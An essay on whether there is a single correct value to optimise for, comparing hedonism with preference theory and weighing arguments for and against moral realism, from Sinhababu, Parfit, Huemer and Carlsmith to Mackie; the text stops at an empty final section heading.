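# Whether there is one correct value to optimise for, and whether evolved or widely held preferences can justify it

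## What it means to call a value correct

In ethics, a value is something worth having or bringing about, such as pleasure, knowledge or freedom. Philosophers disagree about which things are valuable and about whether such questions have correct answers at all. Both disagreements matter for very long-term planning. A health minister can build hospitals without deciding why health is good, but someone who asks what the next million years should contain has to decide what is good and why, because different answers point to very different futures.

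Theories that disagree about what makes a life go well can still recommend the same actions. Hedonism holds that pleasure is the only final good and suffering the only final bad. Preference-satisfaction theory holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are fulfilled. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse on whether future people will agree about the good, points out that the two theories now recommend much the same things. Health, wealth and autonomy help people feel good and get what they want, so a hedonist and a preference theorist can support the same vaccination campaign even though neither thinks health is good for its own sake.

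The hedonist and the preference theorist agree only while their means are limited. Suppose that a civilisation has cured the common diseases, ended poverty and learned to reshape minds. The hedonist can now aim at pleasure directly, and her ideal life may resemble uniform bliss, in which a mind has hardly any preferences left. The preference theorist sees little to fulfil in that life and would rather fill the world with people who complete demanding projects. Such projects can involve years of tedium and pain, which the hedonist counts as a loss. The invented numbers below illustrate this disagreement.

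| Possible future | Value by the hedonist's measure | Value by the preference theorist's measure |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it is | 1 | 1 |
| A world without disease or poverty | 5 | 5 |
| A world of undifferentiated bliss | 1,000 | 3 |
| A world of completed projects | 20 | 1,000 |

The hedonist and the preference theorist both want a world without disease or poverty. After that they reach what Forethought calls a fork in the future, where pursuing a near-best outcome on one view rules out a near-best outcome on the other. The hedonist gives the world of completed projects 2 per cent of the value of the world of bliss, while the preference theorist gives the world of bliss 0.3 per cent of the value of the world of projects. More information about consequences would not settle their disagreement, though it might settle one between two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only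 because they expect different effects from it.

Forethought presents this divergence as likely but not certain. The two theories could agree again if someone designed beings whose one strong wish was to feel pleasure. But a preference theorist with fixed resources would have reason to look for wishes that take even less to fulfil, such as a wish that a distant rock stay where it is, and a hedonist would see no value in fulfilling those.

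A planner might care about pleasure itself and keep pursuing it even if she learned that something else was better. Or she might want whatever is best and believe, for now, that pleasure is it. Forethought treats these as different motives, and only the second gives her a reason to ask whether there is a correct theory of what is best, and which one it is.

### The main terms

Something has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having because it helps to get something else. For the hedonist, the vaccination campaign has instrumental value and the pleasure it makes possible has final value. Many writers say "intrinsic value" where they mean final value, but Korsgaard (2012) argues in *Two distinctions in goodness* that the two differ. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) follows the philosopher G. E. Moore in tying intrinsic value to a thing's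 internal properties. A wedding ring could then have final value without intrinsic value. Its owner may treasure it for its own sake because of its history, which a perfect copy with the same internal properties would lack.

A value function is a rule that gives each possible future a number, higher for better. Each column of the table is a small value function. To optimise for a value is to choose the action with the highest expected amount of it, which is found by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a project has a 1 per cent chance of producing the world of bliss and a 99 per cent chance of leaving the world as it is. For the hedonist, its expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99. This is higher than the 5 he assigns to a certain route to the world without disease or poverty, so an optimising hedonist takes the gamble. For the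 preference theorist, the same project is worth 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, and he refuses it. The two planners can therefore disagree even while they have few resources, if they are willing to bet on the distant future.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains the idea with a diamond that is made of carbon and worth $1,000. The diamond would still be made of carbon if everyone believed otherwise, but it would be worth more if everyone thought it was. A realist holds that some moral truths are like the fact about carbon. On this view, torture for amusement would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.

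Antirealism is the view that no moral claims are true independently of what people think or want. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgements do not aim at truth. A. J. Ayer, for example, compared "Stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Error theorists hold that moral judgements do aim at truth but are never true, which is much how an atheist regards claims about God. Other antirealists accept that there are moral facts but think these depend on what people think or want, as a diamond's price does.

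Subjectivism and constructivism both fit this last description. According to subjectivism, what is good depends on someone's preferences, so living alone can be good for a person who longs for solitude and bad for one who dreads it. Some subjectivists look to idealised preferences, meaning what someone would want if they were fully informed and had reflected carefully. A thirsty traveller wants to drink from a well, but she would want to avoid it if she knew the water was poisonous. Specialists often keep "subjectivism" for a narrower thesis, that "Stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing". According to constructivism, moral truths are whatever follows from a valuer's own standpoint or from a specified procedure. A constructivist might call a division of food fair if people would choose it without knowing which share they would get.

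Preference-satisfaction theory is a view about what makes a life go well, and it does not imply subjectivism. A realist can accept it by holding that fulfilling people's preferences is good whatever anyone thinks about it. A hedonist and a preference theorist may both be realists, in which case at least one of them is wrong about what makes a life go well.

### Five separate claims

People who speak of the correct value to optimise for usually have several claims in mind at once:

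1. Some claims about value are true.
2. One final value is the true one, and other good things are good only as means to it.
3. This value ranks every possible future against every other.
4. People can know what it is.
5. People should bring about as much of it as they can.

Subjectivists and constructivists can accept that some value claims are true. Anyone who wants the correct value to be a matter of fact rather than taste needs a stronger view, moral realism. A realist can still think there are several final values, for example that pleasure, knowledge and friendship are all worth having for their own sakes. Realism also does not imply that the same values bind everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes someone who is both a realist and a relativist, because they believe that different duties apply to different social castes and that this is simply how the universe is.

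People who agree on a single final value can still disagree about which future is better. Two hedonists, for example, might compare a future in which one billion people each enjoy 10 units of pleasure with one in which twenty billion people each enjoy 1 unit. A hedonist who adds up pleasure prefers the larger population, because its total is 20 billion units rather than 10 billion. A hedonist who looks at the average prefers the smaller population, because its average is 10 units per person rather than 1.

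There may also be no complete ranking of futures. A ranking is complete if, for any two futures, either one is better or they are equally good. Someone who cares about both pleasure and fulfilled preferences, but has no rate of exchange between them, can rank the world without disease or poverty above the world as it is, because it has more of both. They cannot rank the world of bliss against the world of completed projects. Anyone who writes down a value function has already assumed that the ranking is complete, because the function gives each future a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is greater.

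Realism does not guarantee that anyone can find the moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a tension between hoping for objective values and hoping for guaranteed access to them, because if the facts do not depend on what people think, everyone can be mistaken about them.

Even a planner who knew the complete and correct ranking of outcomes might deny that she had to bring about the best one. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes two alternatives to maximising. Satisficing requires only that people have enough of certain goods. A rights-based view holds that there are things nobody may do to a person, even for the sake of a greater total. Someone who believes in rights can agree that a future would contain more value and still refuse to kill an innocent person to bring it about.

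### Explaining a value and justifying it

The causes that explain why people hold a value may not justify it, because they may give no reason to think it correct. Forethought's essay gives the example of the Mormon Church, which once endorsed polygamy and came under heavy pressure from the US federal government to end it. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, reported a divine revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Federal pressure explains much of their disapproval, but it gives no reason to think polygamy right or wrong.

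Gabriel argues that nobody can work out what people ought to do just by studying what they do or already believe, because they could be mistaken. But the origin of a belief can still bear indirectly on whether it is justified. If the belief came from a process with no tendency to produce true beliefs, that may be a reason to trust it less. According to an evolutionary debunking argument, a belief about values loses its justification because natural selection produced it without tracking moral truth.

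Natural selection operates when individuals differ in some trait, their offspring inherit the difference, and the difference affects how many offspring survive to reproduce. Fitness is expected success in leaving descendants or gene copies, measured over a stated period. It is defined by expected success because a well-adapted animal may die young by bad luck. The period matters because a bird that lays ten eggs but cannot feed the chicks starts with more offspring than a bird that lays four and raises them all, but ends with fewer. Small differences in fitness accumulate over generations. If carriers of an inherited trait start at one for every thousand non-carriers and leave 1.1 times as many surviving offspring in each generation, then after 50 generations the ratio has grown by a factor of about 117, to roughly one carrier for every eight or nine non-carriers. Selection can produce very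 rare outcomes without anyone aiming for them. Only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, as Forethought observes, but flight evolved more than once. Preferences can spread by the same process. An evolved preference is one that people tend to have because it helped their ancestors reproduce, and a taste for sweet food is a plausible example.

People who want to justify a value have mainly appealed to moral facts, evolution or wide agreement. An appeal to moral facts fits the idea of a correct value most directly, but anyone who makes it has to show that such facts exist and that people can learn them. An appeal to evolution may take as the goal either fitness itself or the preferences that evolution gave people. Both versions need an extra premise to get from cause to justification. "Selection favoured a taste for sweet food" supports "sweet food is good" only with a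 principle such as "what selection favoured is good", which biology does not supply.

Wide agreement could justify a value in more than one way. It might be evidence of a moral fact, just as the agreement of independent witnesses is evidence of what happened. Some constructivists hold that agreement under the right conditions itself makes a value correct. Gabriel, more modestly, sees the central task as finding fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than identifying the "true" ones. Finding such principles would justify a policy without showing that any final value is correct. Anyone making these appeals needs to establish what people agree about, since people who all value health may value it as a means to something else. They also need to establish whether reflection would bring people's views closer together or drive them apart.

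### How philosophers divide on moral realism

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* come from the latest edition of a survey of professional philosophers, which ran from 15 October to 16 November 2020. Of the 7,685 philosophers in the target group, 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. Of the 1,719 who answered the question on moral realism, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards it, 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, and 13 per cent gave another answer. These figures overlap slightly because respondents could endorse more than one option. The sample leans heavily towards one part of the profession, with more than half of the respondents working mainly in the United States and 1,430 placing themselves in the analytic tradition.

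The figure of 62 per cent probably overstates support for realism in the sense defined above. Some philosophers use the word to mean only that some moral claims are true, which a constructivist can accept. A more detailed question, which 1,024 respondents answered, listed constructivism separately, and 21 per cent accepted or leaned towards it. Another 32 per cent favoured naturalist realism, which places moral facts within the world that science describes, and 27 per cent favoured non-naturalism, which denies that they fit there. Allowing for people who chose both, a smaller majority of between 52 and 58 per cent picked at least one of these two realist positions.

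Far fewer philosophers support the theories that would give a planner a single thing to maximise. Asked about well-being, 13 per cent of 967 respondents favoured hedonism and 19 per cent favoured desire satisfaction, the survey's name for preference-satisfaction theory. A majority, 53 per cent, favoured the objective list, the theory that several things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On a separate question, 31 per cent of 1,741 respondents favoured consequentialism, the family of theories in which acts are judged by their outcomes. A supporter of the objective list could still weight the items to give each future one overall score, but would then need to justify the weights.

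## Arguments that one value is correct

Philosophers who think some value is correct argue from what pain and pleasure feel like, from a preference that seems irrational although it is consistent, or from the history of moral opinion. Others appeal to what people stand to lose by ignoring moral realism, without offering evidence for it.

### What pain and pleasure feel like

Someone who touches a hot stove hardly needs an argument to know that the pain is bad, and hedonists have long treated this as evidence for their view. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, defined pleasure in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) as feeling that the person who has it apprehends, at least implicitly, as desirable. Hewitt (2008) goes further in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* and argues that goodness and badness are qualities of experience. Hewitt, who later published as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette,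 thinks all pleasant experiences share a quality that only the word "goodness" describes accurately. In her view, people get their concept of goodness from feeling that quality, and their concept of badness from pain and sadness.

Hewitt's claim would make pleasure one good thing. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, tries to show why people should believe in no others. In outline, he reasons as follows:

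1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is wrong.
2. People disagree widely about fundamental moral questions, so moral error is widespread.
3. Where error is widespread, people should keep only the beliefs that come from a reliable process.
4. Introspection of one's own experience is reliable, and it produces the belief that pleasure is good and pain is bad.
5. No other process that produces moral beliefs is reliable.

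*Conclusion:* the only moral beliefs people should keep are that pleasure is good, that pain is bad, and whatever follows from these.

To illustrate the second premise, Sinhababu cites the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. No one in the poem thinks the killings worth avenging, and they form part of a happy ending. Sinhababu argues that the factual beliefs that might seem to explain such moral differences are often rationalisations, since a man committed to male authority will easily believe that women are less intelligent.

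He supports the fourth premise by comparing pleasure with colour. A person who looks at a lemon can attend to her experience of yellow and notice that it is bright. He thinks she can attend to a pleasure in the same way and notice that it is good, and that anyone who denied this would be as mistaken as someone who denied that her experience of yellow was bright.

The first premise already assumes much of moral realism. A constructivist can say that two people who disagree about a moral question are both right, each from their own standpoint, and Sinhababu sets this view aside without much argument. A convinced antirealist therefore has little reason to accept the premise, unless the comparison with colour is enough to persuade her.

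G. E. Moore gave a reason to doubt the comparison. A person can know that something is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good, which suggests that "pleasant" and "good" do not mean the same. Hewitt offers two explanations for why the question feels open. First, people also have a concept of what is good all things considered, and a pleasure can fail that test because of its consequences. Second, people easily mistake the good or bad things they associate with a pleasure for a property of the pleasure itself. Both explanations may be true, but a critic can picture a pleasure apart from its consequences and associations and still find the question open.

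The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while their bodies floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life. They want to write a novel or have a friend, and the machine would only give them the experience of doing so. If they are right to refuse, something besides experience is valuable for its own sake.

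Sinhababu agrees that hedonism has counterintuitive implications, such as those about the experience machine. He answers that intuitions about the machine come from processes that his fifth premise rules out. Wide agreement does not make these intuitions reliable, because evolution or upbringing can lead everyone into the same error. His argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth premise. Even if introspection reveals that pleasure is good, it cannot reveal that friendship is worthless, because friendship depends partly on what happens outside the mind. Sinhababu accepts this, and his hedonist doubts other moral facts without denying them. So if intuitions about the machine were even modestly reliable, that would be enough to bring friendship and achievement back into consideration.

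Malicious pleasures raise a different difficulty for hedonism. A torturer who enjoys his victim's screams seems to make things worse by enjoying them, yet a hedonist has to count the enjoyment as a gain. The victim's pain will normally outweigh that gain, but if a man spends his evenings delighting in hallucinations of torture, there is no victim and a hedonist has only pleasure to count. Sinhababu's discussion of guilty pleasures suggests an answer. Someone who feels disgust about sex may judge even its pleasure to be bad, but her judgement comes from the disgust and is not evidence about the pleasure. A hedonist can explain horror at the hallucinating man in the same way. Whether this is convincing depends on whether a pleasure's value can come from its object. Those who think delight in cruelty is bad because of its object will not expect introspection to settle the matter.

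The argument also has to get from "this is good for me" to the claim that everyone should maximise total pleasure. Sinhababu first returns to the lemon. If other people have exactly the same experience of yellow, it must be bright too, and if they have exactly the same pleasure, it must be good. He also needs pleasure to be morally good, not merely good for the person who feels it, so he proposes that moral feelings represent things as empathy does, by sharing their character. On this account, horror at the outbreak of a war is accurate because it is unpleasant, like the suffering to come. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he defines the good as whatever should please every possible moral perceiver, and claims that only pleasure qualifies. In the earlier argument he states his account of moral feelings but defers its defence, so this step is much less secure than the one about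 introspection.

Hewitt argues that pursuing anything except the greatest total balance of good over bad experience would arbitrarily ignore some experiences. An egoist might agree that a stranger's toothache is bad and still ask why he should pay for the dentist. Someone who did pay might still refuse to add up pleasures across people. A larger population can have a greater total of pleasure even if each member has less, but nobody in it feels the total, so introspection cannot show that the total matters more than the average. Hewitt defends adding on other grounds. Sinhababu concedes that someone could accept all his evidence about pleasure and still coherently believe in duties that override good consequences, but he thinks they would have no evidence for those duties.

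### The man who does not care about Tuesdays

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), described a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains in the usual way, with one exception. He is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. If he has to choose between an agonising operation on Tuesday and a mild headache on Wednesday, he chooses the operation. He knows that the operation will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, and he has no superstition about the day. Most people who hear of him think that something has gone wrong, and realists have turned this reaction into an argument:

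1. The man's preferences are consistent, and he has no false beliefs about pain, time or himself.
2. His indifference to Tuesdays is nevertheless a mistake.
3. If a consistent and fully informed preference can be a mistake, something other than people's preferences must make it one.

*Conclusion:* some claims about what people have reason to want are true whatever anyone wants.

The case is awkward for subjectivists who appeal to idealised preferences. They can usually explain why a preference is foolish by pointing to something the person has overlooked, such as poison in the well they want to drink from. The man in this case has overlooked nothing, so more information and reflection would not change his preference.

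Sharon Street rejects the second premise. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she argues that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values, so someone with strange but fully coherent values makes no mistake. She holds that even a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer, is not wrong about any fact about value, though other people's own values give them every reason to stop him. A later section covers her evolutionary argument against realism.

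Street also argues that the example changes once people imagine it in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post critical of her paper, describes two readings that she distinguishes. On the first, the man is indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays. His preferences change at midnight, and he bitterly regrets having booked the operation. His Monday self has in effect schemed to make his Tuesday self suffer. This looks bad in the way that harming another person does, and an antirealist can criticise the scheme by the standards the man himself will hold the next day. On the second reading, he stays indifferent when Tuesday comes, so he has the sensation during the operation but does not mind it. A sensation he does not mind is hardly agony, and his willingness to undergo it no longer seems strange.

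A realist can instead suppose that the man hates the pain while it lasts but still thinks, even on the operating table, that he was right to give it no weight when he planned his week. Street is committed to saying that this man also makes no mistake, which many people will find hard to believe. An antirealist can explain their reaction by saying that they imagine themselves in his place, where indifference to Tuesdays would clash with almost everything else they want. For anyone who has weighed that explanation and still thinks the man is wrong, the example remains some evidence for realism. But the realist has no further premise that could persuade someone who does not share the reaction.

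The Tuesday example also does not settle what makes agony bad. Hewitt and Sinhababu would point to how it feels, which is the same every day. A preference theorist would point out that the man on the table strongly wants the pain to stop. Someone who believes in several goods could include freedom from agony among them.

### Moral progress

Slavery was once legal across much of the world, and few people now defend it. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), takes such changes as a sign that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and thinks the best explanation is that people are converging on moral truths that were not obvious at first. Peter Singer, who defends impartial benevolence as a product of reason, has asked whether the widening of moral concern could be an accident. The most ambitious version comes from Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*.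 By liberalism he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual, and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. His argument has this shape:

1. Over many centuries, societies across the world have moved towards liberal moral views.
2. Biological evolution is too slow to explain the change, and purely cultural explanations would require large coincidences between societies.
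3. The change makes sense if liberalism is correct and people have gradually come to see that it is.

*Conclusion:* liberalism is probably the objectively correct moral view, and people can discover moral facts.

Huemer thinks people discover these facts by reasoning, much as they do in mathematics, once they overcome the biases that get in the way.

Agreement can have causes that have nothing to do with good reasons. In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan grants that moral views have converged and lists many such causes. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people in a dark room a spot of light that appeared to move. Their reports of the movement differed widely at first but converged when they had to describe it to a group. Political pressure can produce agreement on a larger scale. Non-Muslims in early Islamic states paid a special tax, which gave them a reason to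 convert, and later generations came to hold the new values sincerely. Sometimes people want agreement for its own sake, as when a football team needs a shirt colour and does not much mind which. Scientists could in principle agree for bad reasons too, but they mostly share a method for settling disputes, and Hassan argues that people with fundamental moral disagreements do not.

Defenders of Smith and Huemer answer that a list of separate causes cannot explain a single worldwide pattern. Hassan replies that one social mechanism could produce the whole pattern. In Nietzsche's account, for example, equality spread because it protected the weak, who are numerous in every hierarchical society, and it reached new areas of life as people found more ways to use it for protection. Hassan thinks the mere possibility of such explanations defeats the argument, whether or not Nietzsche was right. This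 seems too quick, because Huemer claims to have the *best* explanation, and a critic needs a rival that fits the history about as well.

The philosopher Nathan Cofnas offers a more specific rival explanation for the convergence on liberal values. He suggests that early human groups resembled those of chimpanzees, with dominant males in charge, until hunter-gatherers overthrew them several hundred thousand years ago and set up egalitarian norms, at least among adult men. In his account, hierarchy returned with agriculture, but most people in the new hierarchies disliked mistreatment and pressed for more liberal treatment out of self-interest. As societies grew richer and less violent, their members found it easier to empathise with others, which further encouraged liberal views. The account doesn't rely on coincidence, because people in every society dislike abuse, and it doesn't require anyone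 to perceive a moral fact. Cofnas concludes that convergence supports neither realism nor antirealism.

Huemer argues that antirealists who count divergence against realism must also count convergence in its favour. To use invented numbers, suppose someone is 50 per cent confident in realism. She gives convergence an 80 per cent chance if realism is true and a 70 per cent chance if it is false, because self-interest would bring most of it about anyway. Seeing convergence should raise her confidence in realism to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53 per cent. Seeing no convergence should lower it to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 40 per cent. So if divergence counts against realism, convergence must count in its favour, as Huemer says and Hassan denies. But it may count for very little, or for nothing if Cofnas is right that both theories predict convergence equally well.

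Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts that Cofnas has defeated the argument for moral facts that are independent of what anyone wants, but thinks it survives for moral facts about which rules best serve people's long-term ends. He draws on David Gauthier, who reasoned that people who compete for scarce goods gain from trade but also suffer from its side effects, such as pollution. It is therefore rational for them to want an agreement that limits those effects, and others will freely accept only fair terms. If morality consists of the requirements of such an agreement, then people who pursue their own interests are responding to moral facts. Theories of this kind predict both convergence and how it should come about, so Arvan thinks historians could test them.

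Arvan calls his view a form of realism, but by the definition above it is antirealist, since it makes moral facts depend on people's ends. He acknowledges that some kings and slaveholders benefited from oppression all their lives, so if morality derives from self-interest, moral requirements may not bind everyone in all circumstances. His theory therefore does not show that slavery was wrong regardless of what anyone wanted.

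Forethought argues that, whichever explanation is correct, modern people learned their values from the process they are judging, so it is unsurprising that they approve of where it has led. If China had been first to industrialise, prevailing values might now be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be more authoritarian. The liberal trend could also result from temporary economic conditions, or from pressure to conform created by trade and the fear of war.

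The record may also be less one-sided than Huemer believes. *Testing Moral Progress* quotes him as saying that it is hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved in the other direction. Forethought identifies several changes over the last two centuries that a total utilitarian might consider losses. Families have become much smaller. If the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people, most of them enjoying life in a rich democracy. Factory farms did not exist in 1900 and now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. People who hold other moral theories would judge these changes differently, but they could also list losses of their own.

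Even real progress might not extend to beings who cannot advocate for themselves. Forethought observes that many groups won better treatment through protest, strikes and persuasion. Chickens cannot organise, and people who do not yet exist cannot argue that they should be created. This fits Cofnas's account well. If self-interest drove most of the improvement, there is little reason to expect the same for these beings.

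### Betting on realism

Some philosophers think moral realism is probably false and act on it anyway. They treat it as a bet that cannot lose:

1. If no value is correct, nothing matters, and no choice is worse than any other.
2. If some value is correct, choices matter.
3. So acting as if realism were true can gain something and cannot lose anything.

*Conclusion:* people should act as if realism were true, however unlikely it is.

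The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this the realist's wager and thinks it has terrible implications. He criticises people who bet on non-naturalism, which places moral facts outside the natural world. In his example, a woman gives non-naturalism a 1 per cent chance and thinks that otherwise there are no moral facts. An angel called Martha, who knows the truth about metaethics, offers her a deal. Martha will give her $100 if non-naturalism is true, but will burn her, her family and a hundred innocent children alive if it is false.

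| If she accepts the deal | Non-naturalism is true (1%) | There are no moral facts (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | She receives $100 | She, her family and 100 children burn |
| What a wagerer counts | A gain of $100 | Nothing |
| What the woman cares about | A small gain | A catastrophe |

By the wagerer's calculation, the deal is worth 0.01 × $100 + 0.99 × $0 = $1, so she should accept. If she also counts what she cares about, she should refuse as long as she would pay more than about $1.01 to prevent the fire.

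Carlsmith's first objection is that the wagerer is overconfident in giving no chance to the view that some things matter even if the natural world is all there is. Giving this view a small chance does not remove the problem. Suppose a man gives 10 per cent to non-naturalism, 1 per cent to the view that things matter in a purely natural world, and 89 per cent to nihilism, the view that nothing matters. Martha offers him two buttons. The red one saves one life if non-naturalism is true, and the blue one saves nine lives if it is false. A wagerer values red at 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 lives and blue at 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, because he ignores the nine people if nihilism is true. He therefore presses red, preferring a 10 per cent chance of saving one person to a 90 per cent chance of saving nine.

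Carlsmith also rejects the first premise. Nihilists believe that there are no facts about what people should do, so they do not believe that people should be indifferent. A mother who becomes a nihilist can still love her children and want to keep them out of a fire. A wagerer may answer that her love has no justification in a world without moral facts, so it should not affect the decision. Carlsmith compares this to a court that hears only witnesses who talk about what *should* happen. A nihilist has nothing to say in those terms, but she wants very much to stop the deal. Ignoring her assumes that only moral facts can guide a choice, which she disputes.

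Some wagerers say that things matter more if non-naturalism is true. Carlsmith notes that this makes the choice between the buttons even stranger. If lives matter ten times as much on that view, the man should press red even when blue would save 99 people. Once people give extra weight to theories on which more is at stake, it is also unclear why they should stop at non-naturalism, since the commands of a god might matter even more.

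A weaker form of the wager can survive. Someone whose own wishes do not favour either option loses nothing by letting a possible moral fact decide. Carlsmith also allows that a person who would otherwise become completely indifferent may do better to accept the wager than to give up on everything. Few people are in that position. A planner who cares about people's friendships and projects would lose something they value by replacing them with uniform bliss because of a 1 per cent chance that hedonism is objectively true.

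### How much each argument would establish

The table compares each argument with the five claims that make up the idea of a correct value to optimise for, on the generous assumption that each argument succeeds.

| Argument | Some value claims are true | Only one final value | Ranks every future | People can know it | People should maximise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and pleasure | Yes | Only if all other moral beliefs are unreliable | Only with a way to measure and add pleasures | Yes | No |
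| Indifference to Tuesdays | Yes | No | No | In part | No |
| Moral progress | Yes | No | No | In part | No |
| The wager | No | No | No | No | No |

Only the argument from pain and pleasure favours a particular final value. Huemer's liberalism combines equality, dignity and opposition to coercion, and a person who accepts all three may refuse to coerce anyone even to produce a larger total of some good. The wager gives people a reason to act as if there were moral facts, but no reason to believe in them or to bet on any particular ones. A hedonist and a preference theorist could both become moral realists, agree that agony on a Tuesday is bad whatever anyone thinks, and still disagree about which future to aim for.

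## Arguments that no single value is correct

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie defended an error theory, which denies that there are any objective values for moral judgements to describe. He therefore rejected the assumption, shared by realist hedonists and realist preference theorists, that there is something to be right about. Other critics don't dispute realism. They argue that there are several final values, that no complete ranking of futures exists, or that careful reflection would lead different people to different conclusions.

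### Mackie on disagreement

Moral codes differ between societies and periods, and between classes in the same society. For example, some societies practise and approve of monogamy, while others practise and approve of polygamy. Mackie's explanation was that monogamy developed in some places for ordinary historical reasons, and people there came to approve of the life they already led. He found this much more likely than that monogamous societies perceive a moral fact about marriage that the others miss. Scientists disagree too, but he attributed their disagreements to a lack of evidence.

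Disagreement alone does not show that a question has no answer. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, points out that the ancient Greeks accepted slavery and people today reject it. It follows only that no view of slavery has always had everyone's support, and the Greeks could still have been wrong.

Enoch also offers self-interest as a rival explanation for much of the variation. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger think that people who do not give almost all their money to famine relief behave nearly as badly as murderers. Even if they are right, it is no surprise that almost everyone disagrees, since anyone who agreed would have to give up most of their belongings or think very badly of themselves. Self-interest also predicts which side people take, as when the American South defended slavery and the North condemned it. It predicts more disagreement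 about economics than about theorems, because theorems rarely cost anyone money.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) identifies a gap in Mackie's reasoning. Even if people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, there may still be moral facts about marriage. Mackie's explanation removes one possible reason to believe in such facts. It counts directly against them only with a further premise, such as that people would agree about the moral facts under favourable conditions. A realist can accept this premise and deny that conditions have been favourable. Parfit observed that people have pursued secular moral reasoning for only a short time, and thought it reasonable to hope for agreement later.

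A disagreement that survived good conditions would trouble realists more. Some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attributed the difference to a culture of honour that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many Southern settlers came from herding regions, where a reputation for violent retaliation helped a man protect his cattle from thieves. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue that neither Northerners nor Southerners seem to be missing any relevant facts, so their disagreement might last. They offer the example tentatively, and a realist can reply that few people in either region have examined their views about honour systematically. Philosophers do not agree on what proper examination involves, so it is hard to show that any actual disagreement would survive it.

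Some realists concede that the most disputed moral questions have no determinate answer but insist that other moral questions do. Enoch doubts that this helps much. If there is no fact about whether abortion is permissible, then campaigners on both sides are mistaken, because each side thinks there is one. The concession would be especially damaging for anyone who wants a correct value to optimise for, because the nature of the good is itself a long-disputed question. Less disputed claims, such as "pain is bad" and "parents should look after their children", do not amount to a value function.

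Even if there are moral facts, disagreement could also prevent people from knowing them. The philosopher Sarah McGrath holds that a person's belief is not knowledge if someone else denies it and she has no more reason to think the other person is mistaken than to think she is. The belief that pain is bad passes this test, because almost everyone shares it. Hedonism is less likely to pass, because a majority in the PhilPapers survey favoured the objective list. A hedonist needs some reason to think the majority is mistaken, and Sinhababu tries to provide one by claiming that their intuitions come from unreliable processes.

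### Mackie on queerness

Mackie's other main argument is that objective values would have to be very strange. "Go to bed now" is usually advice, which no longer applies if the listener does not care about a good night's sleep, but "Don't murder children" still applies to a man who enjoys murdering them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* explains that Mackie accepted unconditional demands inside a human institution, such as the chess rule that a player must move his bishop diagonally, whatever he would prefer. Mackie rejected demands that bind people without any institution behind them, because such demands would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe" and people would need an equally strange faculty to detect them.

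*The Argument from Queerness* explains that the objection to objective values is that they seem to have no place in the scientific account of the world. Their strangeness alone proves little, since quarks and black holes are also strange, and physicists believe in them. Another puzzle is how values depend on natural facts. Two assaults that are alike in every natural respect cannot differ in how wrong they are. Yet a person can accept every natural fact about an assault and deny, without contradicting himself, that it was wrong. If the natural facts do not entail the wrongness, it is unclear why two assaults with the same natural facts must be equally wrong.

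Realists often reply that Mackie relies on unconditional demands himself. A man who smells smoke and sees flames has a reason to believe his house is on fire, even if he would much rather not believe it. If there are no reasons of this kind, nobody has a reason to accept Mackie's conclusion. This is a good answer to a general objection to unconditional demands, but it does little to show that there is a correct final value. Rules of logic and evidence may be the only unconditional demands there are, and they give no reason to prefer a world of bliss to a world of completed projects.

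Naturalist realists avoid the strangeness by identifying goodness with a natural property, much as chemists identified water with H2O. People could then learn about goodness in ordinary ways. Hewitt's theory has a similar attraction because the feeling of pain is familiar. A follower of Mackie will ask what reason someone has to promote the natural property if they don't care about it. A naturalist may answer that they have none. Goodness would then be real, but people indifferent to it would make no mistake in ignoring it, and the claim that everyone should maximise it would lose its force.

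### Conflicts between values

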